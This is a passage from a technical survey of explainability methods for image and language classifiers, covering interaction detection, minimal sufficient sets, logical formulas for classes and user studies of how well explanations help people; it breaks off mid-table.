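SPEX looks for large interactions without listing every pair. It assumes that only a few interactions are large, and writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms, with one coefficient for each set of features. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction over all settings of the other features, so it has the same sign as that average. SPEX hides features in patterns chosen so that each measurement mixes many coefficients, of which usually at most one is large. Switching a chosen group of features between hidden and shown flips the sign of that coefficient in the measurement if its set contains an odd number of features from the group. By repeating this with different groups, SPEX can work out which features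 the set contains. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which makes the decoding tolerant of noise.

For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features, although there are 79 million sets of that size or smaller. It has scaled to about 1,000 features. In one test, a language model answered a question from a text of 128 sentences, and the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. In another, a vision–language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other because they were partly redundant. A gallery of patches can't distinguish these two cases. Each result concerns only one input.

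*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the observation that when a set of features interacts strongly, its subsets usually have large effects too. In a sample of film reviews and captioned images, removing one feature from one of the strongest sets left another of the strongest sets over 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the outputs for randomly masked inputs, then reads the interactions from the trees. This works less well when the subsets of a strong interaction have little effect. If a classifier requires a bed or a window but not both, neither object has an effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's fit.

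The same method can test combinations of training examples. Butler and colleagues trained image classifiers on different subsets of a dataset and measured how strongly each one favoured the correct class for a test image. Near-duplicates had negative interactions, since one could replace the other. Some images from different classes had positive interactions, because the classifier needed them together to place the boundary between those classes. Scoring each training image's influence on its own would not reveal these interactions. The researchers also switched off parts of a language model called attention heads, instead of hiding inputs, and found more interaction in the deeper layers, particularly between heads in the same layer.

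H-Sets looks for interactions between individual pixels. It starts from an important pixel and computes the mixed second derivative of the class's logit with respect to this pixel and every other one. This derivative is the four-score interaction for very small changes. H-Sets groups the starting pixel with those for which the derivative is large enough, and repeats the process until it has five sets. It only works on smoothed networks, because the second derivatives of an ordinary ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the derivatives can underestimate interactions where the output has levelled off.

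A deeper problem is that H-Sets can't express cases where either of two concepts is enough for a prediction. It gives two separate sets together a value at least as large as the sum of their individual values. But if either a bed or a window is enough, the two together should have no more value than one alone.

### How much interaction there is to miss

Lists of concepts with one number each would lose little if networks mostly added up evidence from separate parts of an image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) gives the best argument that they could work this way. It introduces BagNet, a variant of a standard image classifier that evaluates small patches separately and adds up their evidence for each class, ignoring where the patches are. Two objects that never appear in the same patch therefore can't interact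 in its logits.

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a typical input image, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of images. With 17 × 17 patches, it matched AlexNet. ImageNet classification therefore requires surprisingly little interaction between distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge suggest that newer networks improved on older patch-based classifiers mainly by tuning the same kind of strategy. In support, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) cites evidence that ordinary networks can still recognise images whose overall shape has been destroyed, but do badly on sketches that preserve only the shape. However, a network that could classify images by adding up evidence from separate patches may not do so, and naming the main object in an ImageNet photograph may require less interaction than recognising a type of room from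 its contents.

Masking the inputs of ordinary networks gives more direct evidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets. They defined these as sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the network's original confidence and have no smaller subset that does. Their beam search kept 3 or 15 candidates and added one patch at each step. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, which is at most about a fifth of the area.

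Many images had more than one such set. The summary statistics for the wider search give an average of 1.87 sets per image if sets can't share patches, or 4.51 if two sets may share one patch. The paper's breakdown by image doesn't fit these averages, since it lists only one set for 79% of the images when no overlap is allowed, and two to four for about 18%. Even by the lower figures, either of two separate regions is enough for the network in roughly one image in six. A heat map that highlights both regions would not show that either one is enough.

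Shitole and colleagues display the results as structured attention graphs. Each graph has up to three different sufficient sets at the top, each labeled with the network's confidence. The levels below show each set with one patch removed, then two, and so on, until the confidence falls below 40%. The graph shows both alternatives and joint requirements for one image. Vasu and colleagues extend the idea to formulas for whole classes.

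These findings are compatible with BagNet's. A network that only adds up logits can also have several sufficient sets and need every patch in each, because its confidence has to reach a threshold. Minimal sufficient sets therefore show how patches combine on the decision scale, but not whether they interact on the logit scale.

Butler and colleagues compared a purely additive approximation of language and vision–language models with one that includes interactions. Including interactions improved predictions of the models' output for new masked inputs by about 15% to 25%, and the additive approximation stopped improving as they added more data. The additive approximation therefore captures much, but not all, of how these models respond to masked inputs.

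Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found even smaller sufficient sets in three newer networks, averaging about 4% of the image. Their criterion is weaker because the network only has to return the same class, with any confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, the confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. The size also depends on how the search ranks pixels, and another ranking method gave an average of 14%. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence took up about half of the image.

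Kelly and Chockler also showed that a sufficient set may stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. A small group of pixels was sufficient for the network to classify an image as "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the class to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the class was "ladybug" again. A region that is sufficient on a black background may therefore not be sufficient in a real room.

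Whether a cause is sufficient depends on which circumstances we include. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) give the example of a forest that burns after one dropped match in some circumstances but only after two in others. If a sufficient cause has to start the fire in all these circumstances, it must include two matches, even when one was enough.

### Masked photographs are unlike training photographs

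Like ACE's grey filling, a mask adds something the network has probably never seen in training, such as a black rectangle where the window was. The score may then reflect the rectangle as well as the missing window. A black rectangle on a wall could also look like a window at night, in which case the mask hasn't removed the concept.

Such an artefact can create an interaction where none exists. In the first example, the logits were 0, −2, −2 and −4. Suppose that masking lowers the logit by an extra 1, whether it hides one object or two. The measured logits are then 0, −3, −3 and −5, and the interaction is 0 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. If each mask lowered the logit by 1 separately, the last value would be −6 and the interaction would correctly be 0. Artefacts therefore distort the result only when the effect of one mask depends on whether the other is present.

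Shitole and colleagues compared black masks with blurred ones and found that blurring let them explain more images with the same number of patches. They suspect that the edges of black patches introduce false boundaries that lower the network's confidence. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but the blurred object may remain recognisable, especially if the network relies on its colour. Masks with rounded corners also help with the edges, but a mask that follows the outline of a bed still shows the bed's shape.

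A more general precaution is to repeat the test with several kinds of mask and accept only results that agree. Kelly and Chockler define a version of sufficiency that must hold under every mask in a set, which may include another image placed behind the visible pixels. If a bed is sufficient against a black background, a blurred one and a kitchen, the result is much less likely to come from the mask. Using several masks multiplies the number of runs, and agreement between them doesn't rule out an artefact they all share.

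Real photographs of all four combinations would avoid masks, but they rarely match in everything else. An image generator can fill the masked area with plausible wallpaper, although it might also change the light or add a picture to the wall. A researcher can check for this by having the generator replace an equally large patch of bare wall. If the classifier's score changes considerably, the editing itself affects it.

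## Stating combinations as logical formulas and querying them

Masking tests can show which combinations of objects keep one photograph's score high. Describing a whole class requires combining the results from many photographs, and a logical formula can do this while preserving the difference between AND and OR. Vasu and colleagues write such formulas for scene classifiers that have a bedroom class. They use monotone disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs without negation, such as "bed OR (wall AND sofa)".

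### Minimal sufficient sets in one photograph

The method needs photographs with outlined and named objects, such as those in ADE20K. To test a set of objects, the program blurs everything outside the set, softens the edges of the mask, and runs the classifier. Vasu and colleagues define minimal sufficient sets as Shitole and colleagues do, but require a set to keep at least 95% of the original score instead of 90%.

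An average ADE20K photograph has 29 segments, which form over 500 million subsets. Vasu and colleagues therefore use a beam search:

1. Start with every object blurred.
2. Extend each set in the beam by one object at a time, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Set the sufficient sets aside. Keep the highest-scoring of the others as the new beam, and return to step 2.
4. When no sets are left to extend, delete every sufficient set that contains a smaller one.

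Suppose that a photograph shows a bed, a wall, a window and a lamp, and has a score of 0.90. The threshold is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. With a beam of two sets and made-up scores, the search runs as follows:

| Visible objects | Scores | Sufficient | New beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | bed 0.70, window 0.40, wall 0.30, lamp 0.20 | none | bed; window |
| Two | bed + wall 0.88, bed + window 0.80, bed + lamp 0.72, window + wall 0.60, window + lamp 0.50 | bed + wall | bed + window; bed + lamp |
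| Three | bed + window + wall 0.89, bed + lamp + wall 0.89, bed + window + lamp 0.87 | all three | none |

The last step deletes the two larger sets that contain both the bed and the wall, leaving "bed AND wall" and "bed AND window AND lamp". An object is necessary in a photograph if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so the bed seems to be necessary here. But suppose the wall, window and lamp together score 0.86, which is also sufficient. The search never tests this set because it has already dropped the pairs that lead to it. With a beam of three, it would have kept "window + wall", found the set, and shown that the bed isn't necessary.

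Vasu and colleagues prove that the search finds every minimal sufficient set if the beam is wide enough and the score never falls when another object becomes visible. In their experiments they used a beam of three and tried at most five extensions per set, so the search probably missed some sets. It is still better than adding patches in the order given by a heat map. Shitole and colleagues found that ten patches were enough for 80% of images with beam search, compared with only about 50% with the heat map.

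A complete list may also be too long to read. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If the whole image is green, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set. An all-green image of 20 pixels has 184,756 such sets.

### From photographs to a formula for the class

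The sets consist of object names, so the program can compare them across photographs. To build a formula for bedrooms, it collects the minimal sufficient sets of every photograph classified as a bedroom. It then picks the set that applies to the most photographs, adds it to the formula as a clause, removes those photographs and repeats until none are left. This is greedy set cover, which ProtoSelect also uses to choose prototypes. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* uses it for parts of objects. That method finds sufficient image regions, then translates them into names such as "bird head" and "bird wing".

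Six made-up photographs show how it works:

| Photographs | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | bed + wall |
| 2 and 3 | bed + wall; bed + window |
| 4 and 5 | bed + window; wall + window |
| 6 | wall + window |

"Bed AND window" applies to four photographs and the other two sets to three each, so the algorithm picks "bed AND window" first. Photographs 1 and 6 remain, and each needs its own clause. The formula is therefore

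(bed AND window) OR (bed AND wall) OR (wall AND window),

which is true if at least two of the three objects are present.

A shorter formula, "(bed AND wall) OR (wall AND window)", also covers all six photographs. Set cover minimizes the number of clauses, so this formula is better by that standard. But a reader would conclude from it that the classifier always needs a wall, when a bed and a window were enough in photographs 2 to 5. A combination missing from a formula may still be sufficient, because other clauses may already cover its photographs. To find out whether an object is needed, we have to check the sets of the individual photographs.

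The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the shortest formula, as the example shows. But according to Vasu and colleagues, its formula has at most the smallest possible number of clauses multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of photographs, which is about 7 for 1,000 photographs.

### The bedroom formula

For the real bedroom class, Vasu and colleagues list the clauses that apply to at least 3% of the photographs:

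| Clause | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall AND bed | 25% |
| wall AND background | 7% |
| wall AND sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall AND floor AND bed | 3% |

The second clause of "bed OR (wall AND bed)" adds information here, although in ordinary logic the formula means the same as "bed", because any photograph that satisfies the second clause also satisfies the first. Each percentage is the share of photographs in which that set is minimal and sufficient. If the bed alone is sufficient in a photograph, "wall AND bed" can't be minimal there, so the two groups don't overlap. In 26% of the photographs, the score stays above the threshold when only the bed is visible. In another 25%, the bed alone is not enough, but the bed and the wall together are.

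The formula is therefore a list of results for single photographs and can't serve as a rule for new ones. Logically, these six clauses simplify to "bed OR wall", which is true of almost any photograph of a room. For a new bedroom with a bed and a wall, we can't tell from the formula whether the classifier would accept the bed without the wall.

The tally does show, though, that the bed is enough in many photographs and not enough in many others, which a gallery of bedrooms doesn't show. It is less clear whether the wall is necessary in the second group, because those photographs may have other sufficient sets without a wall, and the percentages don't indicate which sets belong to the same photograph.

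The clause "wall" is odd. In 4% of the bedrooms, the score stayed at 95% or more of its original value when everything except the wall was blurred. The classifier may rely on some feature of bedroom walls, or it may still recognise the blurred bed. The six percentages add up to 70%, so at least 30% of the photographs depend on rarer clauses that aren't in the list.

### Agreement with the classifier

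Vasu and colleagues tested the method on two networks, VGG-19 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B (a vision transformer). They trained both networks on the ten largest scene classes in ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, a collection of photographs with labeled object parts. They measured the fraction of the original score that remains when only one sufficient set is visible, and the fraction that remains after the program hides the objects in all the sufficient sets.

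| Dataset | Network | Score with one sufficient set visible | Score with all of them hidden | Agreement of the explanation list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 0.992 | 0.113 | 73.5% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 1.029 | 0.314 | 75.7% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 0.961 | 0.219 | 50.3% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 0.955 | 0.339 | 53.5% |

The first measure is high largely because the search accepts only sets that keep 95% of the score. The second is more informative. For ViT-B, almost a third of the score remains when every listed object is hidden, so the network must also use something else. Vasu and colleagues think extracting more sets could recover what the formula omits.

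They also measured coverage, the share of new photographs of a class that the formula explains. For streets and bedrooms, 20 clauses covered about 85%. But coverage doesn't measure whether the formula also explains other classes, and a clause such as "wall" could equally explain kitchens.

To separate the classes, Vasu and colleagues build an explanation list, a sequence of IF–THEN rules. The algorithm repeatedly adds the set that makes the fewest errors on the photographs not yet covered, and breaks ties by choosing the set that covers more. Suppose "toilet" is sufficient in 30 photographs, all classified as bathrooms, and "bed" in 50, of which 48 are classified as bedrooms. The toilet rule has no errors, so it comes first even though the bed rule covers more. A new photograph gets the class of the first rule that matches, or the most common class if none does.

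The last column of the table shows how often this class matches the classifier's decision. For ViT-B on ADE20K, it matches 75.69% of the time. Vasu and colleagues write that this corresponds to explaining about 85% of the model's behaviour, given the model's own accuracy of about 90%. They evidently divided 75.69 by 90, which gives 84%. But they define the figure as agreement with the classifier's decisions, including its mistakes, so a perfect list would reach 100%, not 90%.

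The division would be wrong even if the 75.69% referred to the true labels. If the classifier is right on 90% of the photographs and the list on 75.69%, the two could agree on between 65.7% and 85.7% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Absence and arrangement

A monotone formula can't express that an object counts against a class. ViT-B's score of 1.029 suggests that this matters, because it means that blurring everything outside a sufficient set raised the score of the class being explained, such as bedroom, on average. Vasu and colleagues explain that this can happen when the blurring removes strong evidence for another class. The increase also violates their proof's assumption that revealing more objects never lowers the score.

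If a toilet makes the classifier reject a room with a bed, the bedroom formula leaves that out, just as patches taken from a single class do. The explanation list can partly make up for this when the toilet rule comes before the bed rule, because the bed rule then applies only to photographs that the toilet rule didn't match. But the order of the rules comes from counting errors, and nobody has tested whether adding a toilet lowers the bedroom score.

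The formulas also leave out arrangement, but for a different reason. The test blurs objects without moving or resizing them. "Bed AND wall" may be sufficient because the bed stands against the wall, but the formula lists only the objects' names. Similarly, the bed may be sufficient in 26% of the photographs because it fills most of the picture there. Testing these explanations would require moving or resizing the bed.

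### Erasing concepts inside the network

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the network's activation vector, without changing the photograph, to find two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set of concepts, meaning that the classification is preserved when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the classification when all the others are kept.

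If we know every set of one kind, we can work out every set of the other. Suppose the minimal sufficient sets are "bed" and "wall AND window". To change the classification, we have to erase at least one concept from each, so the contrastive sets are "bed and wall" and "bed and window". Erasing only the bed doesn't change the classification because the wall and the window are still enough. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relation to look for both kinds at once.

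For each concept, Canizales and colleagues write several captions that mention it, run them through CLIP's text encoder, and average the resulting vectors, so they don't need outlined objects. They then use images to learn a linear map between the classifier's latent space and CLIP's. The vocabularies contain 150 to 300 concepts.

One of their erasure methods makes the smallest change that reduces the dot product with the erased concept to zero and leaves the dot products with the other concepts unchanged. Suppose the erased concept "bed" is (1, 0), "window" is (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph's vector is (1, 1). The photograph's dot product with "window" is 1.4. Removing the "bed" component gives (0, 1), which lowers the dot product with "window" to 0.8. Their method gives (0, 1.75), which keeps it at 1.4. However, this vector is longer than the original, and there may be no real photograph that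 would produce it, so erasure can have the same problem as masking.

The explanations also give each concept a sign. A negative sign means that the image's vector points away from the concept, so an explanation can include the absence of a concept as evidence. For some images of ships, erasing a positive "bay" and a negative "countryside" together changes the classification.

To explain a group of images, such as correctly classified cars, Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation occurs. One search found an average of about 10,000 abductive explanations per image in the most extreme case, satellite photographs of lakes that a network mistook for pasture. But in each of the four groups the paper analyses most closely, five or fewer explanations were enough to include at least one that applied to each image, given the right erasure method.

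Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient if the classification stays the same whichever other concepts are present. Checking every combination of 300 concepts is impossible, so the algorithms test only the case in which all the others are erased and assume that adding a concept back never changes the classification. To test this assumption, the researchers took up to 50 of the most widely applicable abductive explanations for a group of images and added ten random concepts one by one. The classification stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the network and the group.

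Contrastive explanations don't have this weakness. Canizales and colleagues prove that the simple test identifies them correctly even if the assumption is false. We can therefore be more confident when the test finds that erasing a set changes the classification than when it finds that a set is enough to preserve it.

Some of the explanations make no obvious sense. For satellite photographs of annual crops, two of the five most widely applicable explanations for CLIP were the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may be relying on something irrelevant, or the vector for "fairy" may respond to some feature of fields unrelated to fairies. A formula can therefore be logically correct even if its words are misleading.

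### Why exact global reasons are hard to compute

We could also define sufficiency for all inputs at once instead of counting local results. A set of concepts is globally sufficient if knowing which of them are present always determines the output. If every combination of concepts can occur, there is exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, and it contains every concept that can change the output. This set consists of bed and window for both "bed AND window" and "bed OR window", so a global reason in this strict sense identifies which concepts matter but not how they combine.

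Even this set can be very hard to find. Suppose a classifier accepts a photograph if it shows a bed and also meets a complicated condition on the other concepts. The bed matters only if at least one combination of the other concepts meets the condition. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

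Summarising local results is also hard, because finding the smallest set of covering clauses is NP-hard, as Vasu and colleagues point out. They also cite results showing that when a monotone DNF is learned by testing chosen combinations, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the length or the number of clauses. These worst cases explain why practical methods rely on narrow beams, greedy choices and size limits, though ordinary photographs may be much easier. For example, the simplest search in the paper by Canizales and colleagues stops at sets of two concepts.

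### Formulas built from prototypes and neurons

A different approach is to train a second network that produces formulas. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of networks that includes the formula-producing networks of Barbiero and colleagues. Such a network can do the classification itself or learn to imitate another classifier. When it imitates, the formula describes the imitating network, so we also need to know how often that network agrees with the original classifier.

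Their examples illustrate the difference between sufficient and necessary conditions, which a list of concepts alone does not show. "If something has a nose and lips, it is human" gives a sufficient condition for being human, while "If something is human, it has hands and a head" gives a necessary one. The clauses of Vasu and colleagues all state sufficient conditions.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, use a logic explained network to combine prototypes. Their method, GLGExplainer, explains graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, where the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. It has three steps:

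1. For each graph, an existing local method selects the edges that mattered most to the classification. These form one or more small subgraphs.
2. A network turns each subgraph into a vector and assigns it to one of a few learned prototypes.
3. A logic explained network learns to predict the original network's output from the prototypes that occur in a graph, and its formula becomes the explanation.

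One test of GLGExplainer used 1,000 random graphs with up to three shapes attached (a house, a grid and a wheel). A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of these shapes, and otherwise to class 0. Pictures of the three shapes would not convey this rule. GLGExplainer's predictions matched the graph network's on 96% of the test graphs, compared with 81% in a test with molecules and 85% in a test with contacts between people in a hospital.

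The formula also revealed that the graph network had mistakenly learned "at least two" instead of "exactly two". The network misclassified every training graph that contained all three shapes, and the formula likewise put this combination in class 1. This is good evidence that the formula describes the network and not just the labels. The 96% figure does not cover this case, because no test graph contained all three shapes.

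Azzolin and colleagues leave out negations to make the formulas easier to read, so "house AND grid" stands for "house AND grid AND NOT wheel". One of the six prototypes represented subgraphs that already contained at least two shapes. Part of the combination was therefore inside that prototype, and the researchers had to look at its examples to write that part as an AND.

*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds formulas from the neurons in an image classifier's last hidden layer. Its method, VisionLogic, turns each neuron into a predicate, a yes-or-no statement that is true if the activation passes that neuron's threshold. It then joins the predicate patterns found in a class's training images into an OR of ANDs, much as Barbiero and colleagues do with concepts.

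Geng and colleagues found that such formulas can fit the training images too closely to work on new ones, so they instead rank each class's predicates by frequency and choose the class for which the image's true predicates have the best average rank. This method doesn't account for combinations of predicates. Suppose that "bed" ranks first for bedrooms and "window" third. An image with both has an average rank of 2, while an image with only a bed has an average rank of 1. The window makes the bedroom class a worse match, even if the network requires both.

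On ImageNet, VisionLogic agreed with the four networks on 62% to 72% of the images. An average class had between 567 and 1,227 predicates, far too many for a person to read. For one network, VisionLogic found the correct class for 67.3% of the images. The researchers divide this by 83.8%, the share of images that VisionLogic can explain, and get 80.3%. Like the division by Vasu and colleagues, this one is doubtful. An image counts as explainable only if its true class can explain it, so the division leaves out images on which the method was bound to fail.

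Predicates can also contain combinations. To find out what a predicate responds to, the researchers replaced parts of images with random noise and checked whether the predicate became false. One predicate responded to foxes' ears in some images and to church tops in others, which resembles an OR. A predicate can also become false when either of two concepts is masked, which resembles an AND. Mu and Andreas's formulas for single neurons describe combinations of this kind.

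### Asking questions in plain language

A formula with dozens of clauses contains more information than most people want at once. GLARE, the question-answering system by Vasu and Mangannavar, therefore stores the local explanations of a VGG-19 scene classifier in a database. A language model translates each question into SQL, a database query language. To compute a percentage, the query counts the matching images and divides by the number of images in the class. A second language model puts the result into words, and the system adds photographs with the relevant objects highlighted.

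The main version uses Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 artificial questions.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All questions of familiar types | 500 | 95.2% |
| Share of images with both objects (AND) | 10 | 100% |
| Share of images with at least one (OR) | 7 | 100% |
| Combinations of several objects | 35 | 49% |
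| Familiar types in unusual wording | 182 | 45.1% |
| Questions that need unfamiliar SQL constructs | 118 | 19.5% |
| Exactly one of two objects (XOR), among the unfamiliar ones | 9 | 11% |

A translation counts as correct if its query returns the same result as a reference query. The scores therefore measure how well GLARE translates questions, not whether its answers are true of the classifier. If beam search has missed a sufficient set, a correctly translated query can still return a false answer.

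The 95.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, and a program that only matched text patterns got 74.4%. On the 300 questions with unusual wording or unfamiliar constructs, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, but only 35% returned the right result. The model tends to handle unfamiliar constructs by using the closest template from its training. Someone who asks how many bedrooms have exactly one of two objects may therefore get a fluent answer to a different question, without any warning.

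Even when a question is translated correctly, a user can draw the wrong conclusion from the answer. In an example from the paper, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. Of the 15 matching images, 12 have a wall (80%), 9 a sofa (60%) and 8 cushions (53%). These percentages only measure how often the objects appear together. If 80% of the living rooms without a sculpture in the database also have a wall, walls and sculptures aren't associated. If they are associated, the reason may be how people furnish living rooms rather than how the classifier combines the two objects.

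Suppose the database lists, for each photograph, every object in any of its minimal sufficient sets. One photograph has the single set "wall AND sculpture", so the classifier needs both objects there. Another has two sets, "wall" and "sculpture", so either object is enough. Each photograph adds one to the count of walls listed with sculptures, although the classifier uses the two objects differently in each case.

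A query could separate these cases if the database kept each sufficient set intact. It would count the photographs in which both objects belong to the same set and those in which they belong to different sets. These counts would only show how the objects combine to reach the 95% threshold. To measure their interaction on the logit scale, a researcher would still need the four scores from a masking test.

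## What people learn from examples and from rules

People who read a correct formula for how a network combines concepts may still be unable to predict the network's output for a new photograph. Researchers can test what people have learned by showing them a new input and asking them to predict the output. They can also ask the harder question of how the output would change if part of the input changed. In other tests, people try to spot the network's mistakes or choose which of two networks to use.

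Such a test needs a control group that gets no explanation, because people can often guess the answer from common sense. It also matters whether people can still see the explanation while they answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure by Fel, Colin and colleagues in which participants first study a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for new images without any explanation.

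Asking people how well they understand a system is easier, but their answers can mislead. *EUCA* (2021) describes a study by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 users of an online drawing and guessing platform. Users who saw similar examples felt that they understood the AI better. Counterfactual examples didn't always improve people's impression of the AI, because they exposed its limitations. A designer who relied on user satisfaction might therefore remove the examples that are most useful for questions about combinations.

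The odd-one-out tests for ACE and CRAFT are more objective, but they only measure whether a group of patches has a recognisable theme. A person can pass them without knowing how the network uses that theme.

### Predicting the activation of a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn about a unit from the photographs that activate it most. They compared these photographs with synthetic images, which an algorithm produces by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation is very high. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

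In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with natural photographs and 82% with synthetic images, both well above the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 73% of the time when they saw a single strongly activating natural image and 64% when the image was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than the others.

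Weakly activating images tended to help, and three participants said they were important for their decisions. This fits the idea behind criticisms. The paper that introduced MMD-critic includes a pilot study of prototypes with criticisms, and Borowski and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that negative examples help people understand how data are distributed.

These are good results for examples, but the researchers deliberately made the task easy. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, so a participant could choose the one that looked more like the strong examples without knowing which part of the photograph mattered.

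Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing one concept from a photograph.

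Fifty online participants saw each kind of reference image. Those shown nine natural, synthetic or mixed images were right 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

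The need to know which part matters explains only some of the drop from 92% to about 67%. The two copies often differed less in activation than the photographs in the earlier experiment, and people did better when the difference was larger. People also saw no weakly activating images this time. In another version, the researchers showed which part mattered by blurring everything except the most important patch in the natural photographs used as examples, but accuracy stayed the same.

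### Believing wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues tested prototype networks in a more practical setting by asking people to judge whether a network was right. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they included BagNet and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a photograph that contributed to a prediction. Most participants had little experience with machine learning.

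In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct one. The researchers left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for photographs of birds. The last column covers only photographs the network classified correctly.

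| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They accepted the fewest with ProtoPNet, so the problem isn't specific to prototypes. With ProtoTree, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

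ProtoTree is the most interesting case for combinations because each path through its tree is a logical AND. The full tree has 511 branching points, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants in the main study only had to make the last two decisions. For each one, they judged whether the photograph contained a match for a prototype. They chose the right class 33.8% of the time, as we would expect if they got each judgement right 58% of the time.

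Participants tested by Kim and colleagues could follow the logic of a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of the questions correctly. But people's ratings of how similar a prototype was to a region of the photograph had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). This makes a logical rule of little use to them, because they can't tell when its conditions are met.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these studies. It argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their activation values, which is not how many prototype networks use them. Low activation values might have warned participants that a match was weak, so the results may understate what people could learn from a fuller display.

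The participants still valued explanations, even though these had done little to help them recognise mistakes. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and by 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. When participants learned how well they had done, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good".

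### Rules compared with examples

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compares the two formats most directly. The researchers invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Each situation listed three of nine factors. Six of the nine could affect the advice, each through its own rule. For example, more than 17 minutes of planned exercise called for a lower dose, and less than six hours of sleep called for a higher one. The other three, including mood, had no effect.

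Both kinds of explanation contrasted the system's advice with the alternative. The rule-based version gave the thresholds that separated the two. The example-based version described two past situations as similar as possible to the current one, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which the alternative had been. Unlike a set of prototypes, these examples included a case on the other side of the boundary.

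The first experiment measured understanding in 45 participants without diabetes, divided equally into groups that received rules, examples or no explanation. They saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then 30 new situations without it. For each new situation, they had to predict the advice and name the factor that had decided it.

Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, which measured persuasion and performance. This time the system was wrong in a third of the cases because some of its thresholds were incorrect. For instance, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 °C instead of the correct 26 °C. During the learning phase, participants found out after each decision whether it had been correct. They then decided on the dose in 30 new situations while seeing the system's advice and explanation.

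The table gives the outcomes with their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanations had no effect.

| Measure | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation | Rules compared with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
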